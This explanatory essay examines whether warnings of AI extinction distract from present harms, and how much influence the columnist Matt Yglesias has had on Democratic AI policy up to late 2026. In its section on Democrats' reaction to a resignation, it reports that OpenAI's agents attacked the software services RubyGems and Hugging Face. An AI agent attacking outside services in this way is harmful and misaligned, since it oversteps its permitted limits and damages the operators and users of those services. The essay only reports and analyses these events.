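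In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI* (2023), a listener asked why people worried about different harms from the same technology were not natural allies. Klein replied that they were "arguing about what kind of thing we are facing". Many in AI ethics see AI as a product that companies oversell, and think people who talk about superintelligence are helping to advertise it, whether they know it or not. People who think AI could kill everyone see algorithmic bias as a real but comparatively small problem. Each side's priorities follow from what it thinks AI is, so each regards the other's as a distraction.

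Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, also trace much of the dispute to different estimates of the chance that AI gets out of control, but they add a difference in values. People in AI ethics give priority to those who already bear most of society's burdens, while people in AI safety try to protect the greatest number, including future generations. Agreeing on the probability might therefore not end the dispute, though it would surely narrow it, since extinction would kill disadvantaged people too.

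### Do the warnings help AI companies?

The critics give different accounts of what companies gain from talk of extinction. The *Nature* editors thought fear of an all-powerful machine weakened the case for regulation. Cooper thinks companies want regulation, provided it lets them agree to slow down together and keep rivals out. Gebru says companies want to police themselves and avoid liability under existing laws. A company could want all of this if it expected to write the rules, but the evidence for each motive would be different.

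On their blog *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor called the 2023 pause letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates the power of what it criticises. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* gives an example of what can go wrong when people overestimate AI. The news site CNET used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

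In a much worse example, Grossman says that the American military relied too heavily on AI to choose targets in Iran and consequently bombed an elementary school, killing more than 100 children. In his view, harm often comes from people overrating the technology. If so, talk of superintelligence could worsen present harms, as well as distract from them, by encouraging people to trust unreliable systems. But Grossman offers no evidence that warnings about extinction led the officers involved to trust the software.

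*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, breaks the charge of distraction into three steps: hype and investment have increased, talk of extinction caused the increase, and the increase distracts people from present harms. The second step is doubtful because there is a simpler explanation. ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

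Yglesias partly answers the charge. He was talking to worried people in the industry before ChatGPT came out and before their companies were famous, so they are unlikely to have invented the worry to sell a successful product. This is good evidence that they were sincere then, but it is little evidence of how companies use the worry now. Yglesias also argues that these people have shown foresight about technology and business and "become very rich", which supports their judgement but also gives them the financial interest that critics complain about.

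Some AI executives have made the distraction argument. In June 2023 Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called it absurd to spend all our time debating whether a superintelligent machine would make humans extinct. That November Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer challenges. Talk of extinction probably benefits some AI companies and not others, since both men would have been working against their own interests if it benefited the whole industry. Meta was giving its models away, so strict controls on powerful models would have hurt it more than they would have hurt a company that sold access to models on its own servers.

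This may also explain why Grossman says opponents of regulation find fantasies of apocalypse useful, while Yglesias sees them ridiculing anyone who believes in an apocalypse. Opponents can use either tactic to delay a law.

### Does one worry crowd out another?

In his column on Coxon, Yglesias writes that some people on the left see talk of catastrophe as "a kind of shiny-object distraction" from the labour market or algorithmic discrimination. He offers this view as one reason the public discounted earlier warnings, but doesn't rebut it before returning to the resignation.

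Yglesias came closest to answering this in 2022, when he argued that new money for catastrophic risks had not replaced giving to global health. He relied on a chart by Tyler Maule of effective altruist funding by cause. In Slow Boring he also pointed out that wealthy people spend far more on less useful things, such as the $150 million that Stephen Schwarzman gave Yale to renovate a building as a cultural centre. This is a fair reply to someone worried about malaria. But groups that study biased software mostly depend on other funders, and they also compete for journalists' interest and legislators' time, which the chart did not measure.

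Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains why talk of extinction could either reduce or increase attention to present harms. If the two fields compete for a fixed amount of attention, more for AI safety means less for AI ethics. But alarm about extinction could also make people more interested in the consequences of AI generally, which could bring more attention to both fields. Häggström, a mathematician whose sympathies are mostly with AI safety, had expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that such demands came overwhelmingly from AI ethics.

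He cites Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and also leans towards the safety side. In 2023 Grunewald checked what had happened to AI ethics after extinction made headlines that spring. The Biden administration's executive order on AI, issued that October, still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned the same month that playing down existing harms would shift money and legislative attention away from them, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". The Ford Foundation had also given her organisation $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much a year as the foundation's 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years.

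Grunewald also looked at Google searches. In his statistical model, when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and interest in copyright fell by 0.3. For most other topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Several well-known critics of AI gained Twitter followers faster than before. The main evidence that talk of extinction does distract from present harms was Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said other international and national processes were better suited to those problems.

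These figures make it unlikely that AI ethics suffered a sudden collapse in 2023. They don't rule out a smaller loss, because ChatGPT had raised interest in almost everything to do with AI. An organisation could have gained followers and grants and still have ended up with fewer than it would have had without the talk of extinction. Grunewald admitted that his model left out likely causes of this kind, and funders may have been slow to change their priorities. The executive order lasted only until January 2025, when Donald Trump revoked it, removing its provisions on both bias and safety testing.

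Experiments can separate the effect of extinction talk from other causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would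 matter.

Reading about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their rating of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not statistically reliable. In the third experiment, people in every group still considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

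One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, was larger and showed no such drop. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* points out that any bias among the researchers probably favoured finding distraction, since Hoes announced the results in a post that called extinction "sci-fi doom".

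Reading five headlines once is much less exposure than years of news coverage, but other research also suggests that the public is hard to distract from immediate problems. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They said that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public action. Coxon's resignation ten months later showed that extinction can get attention, though it is too early to know whether that attention will last.

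None of this settles how talk of extinction affects legislators' agendas. A survey respondent can rate every danger as serious, but a committee that spends a month on one bill has a month less for the others. A few advisers or well-organised advocates can also change what the committee works on without changing public opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accordingly treats the Hoes and Gilardi result as evidence about individuals and leaves open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. When Cooper says that AI safety advocates took over the policy discussion, he is talking about their funded network in Washington, so a poll of the public cannot show that he is wrong. Testing his claim would require counting hearings, bills and staff time, and then estimating what legislators would otherwise have done with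 that time.

Klein expected the sides to come closer once Congress had something to legislate about, which he thought would follow an ordinary disaster such as a death, a huge scam or a failure of critical infrastructure. The incidents of 2026 have not yet reconciled Cooper or Gebru to the safety movement. But both sides would benefit from a measure Klein discussed in 2023, which would make AI companies liable for harm they could reasonably have predicted or prevented. He said a microwave's maker is not responsible if you hit someone with it, but is responsible if it explodes because it was badly made. Under such a rule, a company might be liable for a chatbot that encouraged a suicide, which is one of Grossman's examples, or for one that helped someone build a biological weapon. Gebru also objects to companies escaping liability. A law against biased hiring software and a treaty on recursive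 self-improvement overlap less, and a legislature with time for only one would have to choose.

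## How much influence Yglesias has had

*The Incoherence of Matt Yglesias* (Shamshiri, 2026) calls Yglesias's politics "a hollow shell" but describes Slow Boring as a very popular newsletter that reportedly has readers at senior levels of the Democratic Party. Since even a hostile critic grants this, Yglesias probably does have reach in Washington. But officials who read him on housing may skip his columns on AI, and those who read the AI columns may agree with him and do nothing. His readership therefore does not establish that anyone has adopted his arguments about AI, or that they have changed any policy.

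### Who reads him

Yglesias told Business Insider in October 2024 that he had 18,000 paying subscribers (Maher 2025, *More than 50 newsletters earn $500,000+ on Substack*). MediaPost's *Substack's 20 Most Profitable Newsletters* lists 123,000 subscribers, which presumably includes people who get only the free articles. It also lists 184,000 for Noah Smith and 1.4 million for the historian Heather Cox Richardson, so Slow Boring is successful but hardly a mass publication.

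Some Slow Boring readers have unusual power. In 2021, Yglesias's Twitter account was among those most often followed by a group of 150 Biden administration staff. In June 2025 he was due to speak alongside Representative Ritchie Torres at WelcomeFest, which WelcomeStack's *Rep. Ritchie Torres and Matt Yglesias at WelcomeFest 2025* describes as the largest public gathering of centrist Democrats. Crawford, his wife and editor, used to work in Congress.

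The clearest example of officials using his work comes from the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 climate and health law. Some staffers reportedly shared his columns while Democrats were building the law out of a larger bill that had failed. Yglesias (2024), in *Have I been running the Biden Administration?*, said he was proud of this. But he wrote the column to mock people who had decided, after Kamala Harris lost the election, that he had wielded vast influence over the administration, and he said it was "just not true" that he had got the government he wanted. None of this evidence concerns AI, and Yglesias had reasons both to overstate his influence, since a political newsletter sells better if people in power read it, and to understate it, since he would not want to be blamed for the defeat.

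### Who has taken up his arguments

In 2022 Yglesias called himself "a somewhat influential journalist" in Slow Boring. He thought he helped people working on AI risk somewhat by saying that the problem was serious and that nobody should dismiss them as cranks. This modest claim is plausible, because a Democratic staffer who hears the warning from a familiar columnist may be less inclined to dismiss it when a lobbyist repeats it. But such an effect would be hard to detect, and there is little public evidence that politicians have borrowed his arguments about AI.

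The visible responses come mostly from other writers. DeLong answered him at length and rejected his premise. Yglesias also discussed AI on a podcast with the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, which probably reached people who don't usually read about policy. His influence is harder to trace because he got several of his arguments from the AI safety movement, including the defence of Terminator that he found in skluug's post. A politician who makes the same argument may have heard it from Yglesias, from one of his sources or from someone who has read neither.

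Not all of Yglesias's subscribers were persuaded. In the comments on the Terminator column, one reader said it satisfied "nearly all my geekery in a single essay". Another would rather have spent the money on self-driving cars, which he expected to kill people at scale long before killer robots did. A third suggested a treaty. Four months later, the reader who compared Yglesias's warnings to the coming of Zorp also said he already found the AI columns "tedious and repetitive", a phrase Yglesias had just used to explain why he wrote so few of them. Commenters are a small and opinionated group, so these remarks show only that his readers disagreed.

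### How ideas reach Congress

In July 2023, Klein described to 80,000 Hours how writing turns into law. Nothing happens for a long time, then a crisis makes new things possible and legislators pick up whatever ideas are around, a pattern political scientists call punctuated equilibrium. Klein said the ideas have to be "on the shelf" when the crisis comes, and have to come from a source that legislators trust, preferably one they know.

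He said this is why think tanks publish so many reports that nobody seems to read. A report may have only seven readers, but five of them may be the congressional staffers who work on the issue. As he understood it, *Jump-Starting America*, a little-known book by the economists Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson, played an important part in the law that subsidises American chip factories. He doubted that AI regulation would come out of a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety argument developed, but he had seen good ideas from the forum end up in white papers.

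Klein also suggested asking for rules that would slow AI down by forcing it to improve, because he did not think "we need to pause because we think you're going to kill everybody" would be a winning position. Congress could require companies to meet some standard before releasing a product, such as interpretability, the ability to explain why a system produces the answers it does. Nobody knew how to do this well, so a strict rule would have kept the leading systems off the market. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had put explainability in his framework for AI legislation even though people told him it might be impossible.

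This is shrewd politics, but companies would soon point out that a standard nobody can meet amounts to a ban. It also leaves a gap that matters more now than it did in 2023. A rule about releasing products does not stop a company from using an unreleased model for recursive self-improvement.

Yglesias fits part of Klein's description very well. Many Democrats trust him, some know him, and his small audience doesn't matter if it includes the right five people. For years, though, he had few AI policy ideas to offer. In 2022 he said he had told people closer to the technical work that he would like to write columns on AI policy if they had ideas for him, but "they mostly don't". In his 2025 column on AI he fell back on his older agenda. He also wrote in November 2023, as Slow Boring began its fourth year, that he believed completely in the importance of "takes" but that some things required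 something more tangible.

Yglesias's best opportunity came in September 2026, when the public was paying attention. He wrote that there was "at last" a moment when a generalist political columnist who knew the AI safety community could write something useful. His plan appeared six days after Coxon resigned. Klein advised publishing the details before the crisis and letting people criticise them, so that staffers would already have something sturdy to use. By mid-October, Yglesias's newest columns were about old-fashioned moderates and protests against New York's mayor.

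Yglesias has campaigned for longer on housing than on AI. Klein has credited him with a "huge, singular effect" in popularising the view that cities should let people build far more homes. Klein is an old friend, so he may be generous, but Yglesias published a book on the subject in 2012 and has kept making the same demand since. He has written less often about AI and, until recently, made no comparable demand.

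### Why else Democrats might worry about AI

No study isolates Yglesias's effect on AI policy. He thinks writers in general have real influence, but calls it "inherently hard to resolve". *The power of coalition merchants* (Yglesias, 2025) describes one way to measure it, used by Hans Noel, a Georgetown political scientist who thinks columnists help decide which positions go together in a party's programme. Noel looks at whether writers combined two issues before politicians did, in which case the writers may have influenced the politicians.

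Yglesias passes this test because he wrote about AI risk well before most Democrats in Congress showed much interest, but so does everyone else who wrote about it early, including Piper and Yudkowsky. The method works better for a whole class of writers over decades than for one columnist over five years, and several larger events happened in those years.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and gave every politician a reason to think about AI. In July 2023, Klein noted that attention had fallen because there had been no major release since GPT-4, and he expected it to return with the next powerful model. This suggests that attention to AI depends mainly on what AI companies do.

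AI safety advocates also had people in Washington. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* says that Schumer would repeatedly ask people for their "P(Doom)", their estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, and that Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, put hers at 15 percent. The article is hostile, and Schumer did not necessarily accept the estimates he asked for. Still, someone working in a Senate office can explain an idea every day and help draft bills, which a columnist cannot do. Yglesias and this network draw on many of the same researchers, so their effects would be hard to separate even with good data.

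Ideas about AI risk reached the left by another route. The LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for his "flirtations" with Yudkowsky. Both men support a moratorium on building data centres. The left tends to regard Yglesias as an opponent, so he is an unlikely source for Sanders's views.

Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, describe the days after Coxon's resignation as a "mass panic". Anthropic said it had halted several efforts by scientists whose research could have produced biological weapons. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems two months before they attacked Hugging Face. Altman put off selling shares in OpenAI to the public, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay calling on the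 industry to slow down. Wimbish and Dayen suspect that this sudden caution has more to do with the companies' finances than with safety, and they would rather Democrats used existing laws. Their article appeared one day after Yglesias's plan and described an alarm already well under way, so the plan cannot have caused it. His earlier columns might have prepared a few of the people involved, but these incidents would have alarmed them anyway.

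Voters were also angry about electricity bills. In November 2025 Democrats won elections in New Jersey, Virginia and Georgia after campaigning on energy costs that data centres had helped to raise, according to The American Prospect (2025). Mikie Sherrill promised to freeze utility rates in New Jersey, and two Democrats won statewide in Georgia by more than 20 percent. Anger over bills explains why a Democrat might want to restrict data centres, but not why one would worry about extinction. However, a candidate who has found that voters dislike the AI industry has less to lose by talking about extinction.

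### Where Democrats stand

A year ago Democratic leaders were friendly to the industry. In December, The Nation (2025) complained that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, was almost as enamoured of AI as Trump. In February, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, argued in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026), an article on his House office's website, that regulation would not stop AI and that slowing down would let China "write the rules for the next century". Yglesias had made a similar point about China in 2022, but used it as a reason to solve the alignment problem.

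By April the mood in Congress was less confident. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), on Representative Dave Min's House website, describes a subcommittee meeting that "took a turn toward the existential". Members of both parties also worried about more ordinary problems, such as civil servants giving sensitive data to chatbots and people using AI to make pornography of others.

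After Coxon resigned, several writers urged Democrats to go further. Common Dreams' *It's Time for the Democrats to Run Against the AI Apocalypse* (2026), which also appeared in the environmentalist Bill McKibben's newsletter, argued that some politician had a chance to take a "career-defining stance". Atkins's *Taming the AI Monster* (2026), in the Washington Monthly, called for collective action to make sure companies develop AI cautiously.

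The most drastic proposal came from the party's left. In September Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026). It has not become law. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Its target is close to what Yglesias wanted to prevent in September, but he and Casar were responding to the same events, and the resemblance is not evidence that either persuaded the other.

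Sanders has also done more than Yglesias to connect AI risk to a wider political programme, which is the work Noel attributes to columnists. His Wall Street Journal article for a business readership, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, includes the line that AI "kills jobs, equality, connection, democracy and maybe the human race". He cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 70 percent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs and 74 percent said the government was not doing enough to regulate it. Yglesias usually advises Democrats to stress popular, everyday concerns such as the cost of living. A candidate who followed that advice closely would talk about jobs and electricity bills and might not mention the risk of human extinction.

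Democrats won back both chambers of Congress in November, as McDermott (2026) recounts in *Something Has Changed Inside the Democratic Party*. From January they can hold hearings and votes on any of these proposals, but Liccardo's wing of the party may not support a ban, and Trump can veto any bill that passes.
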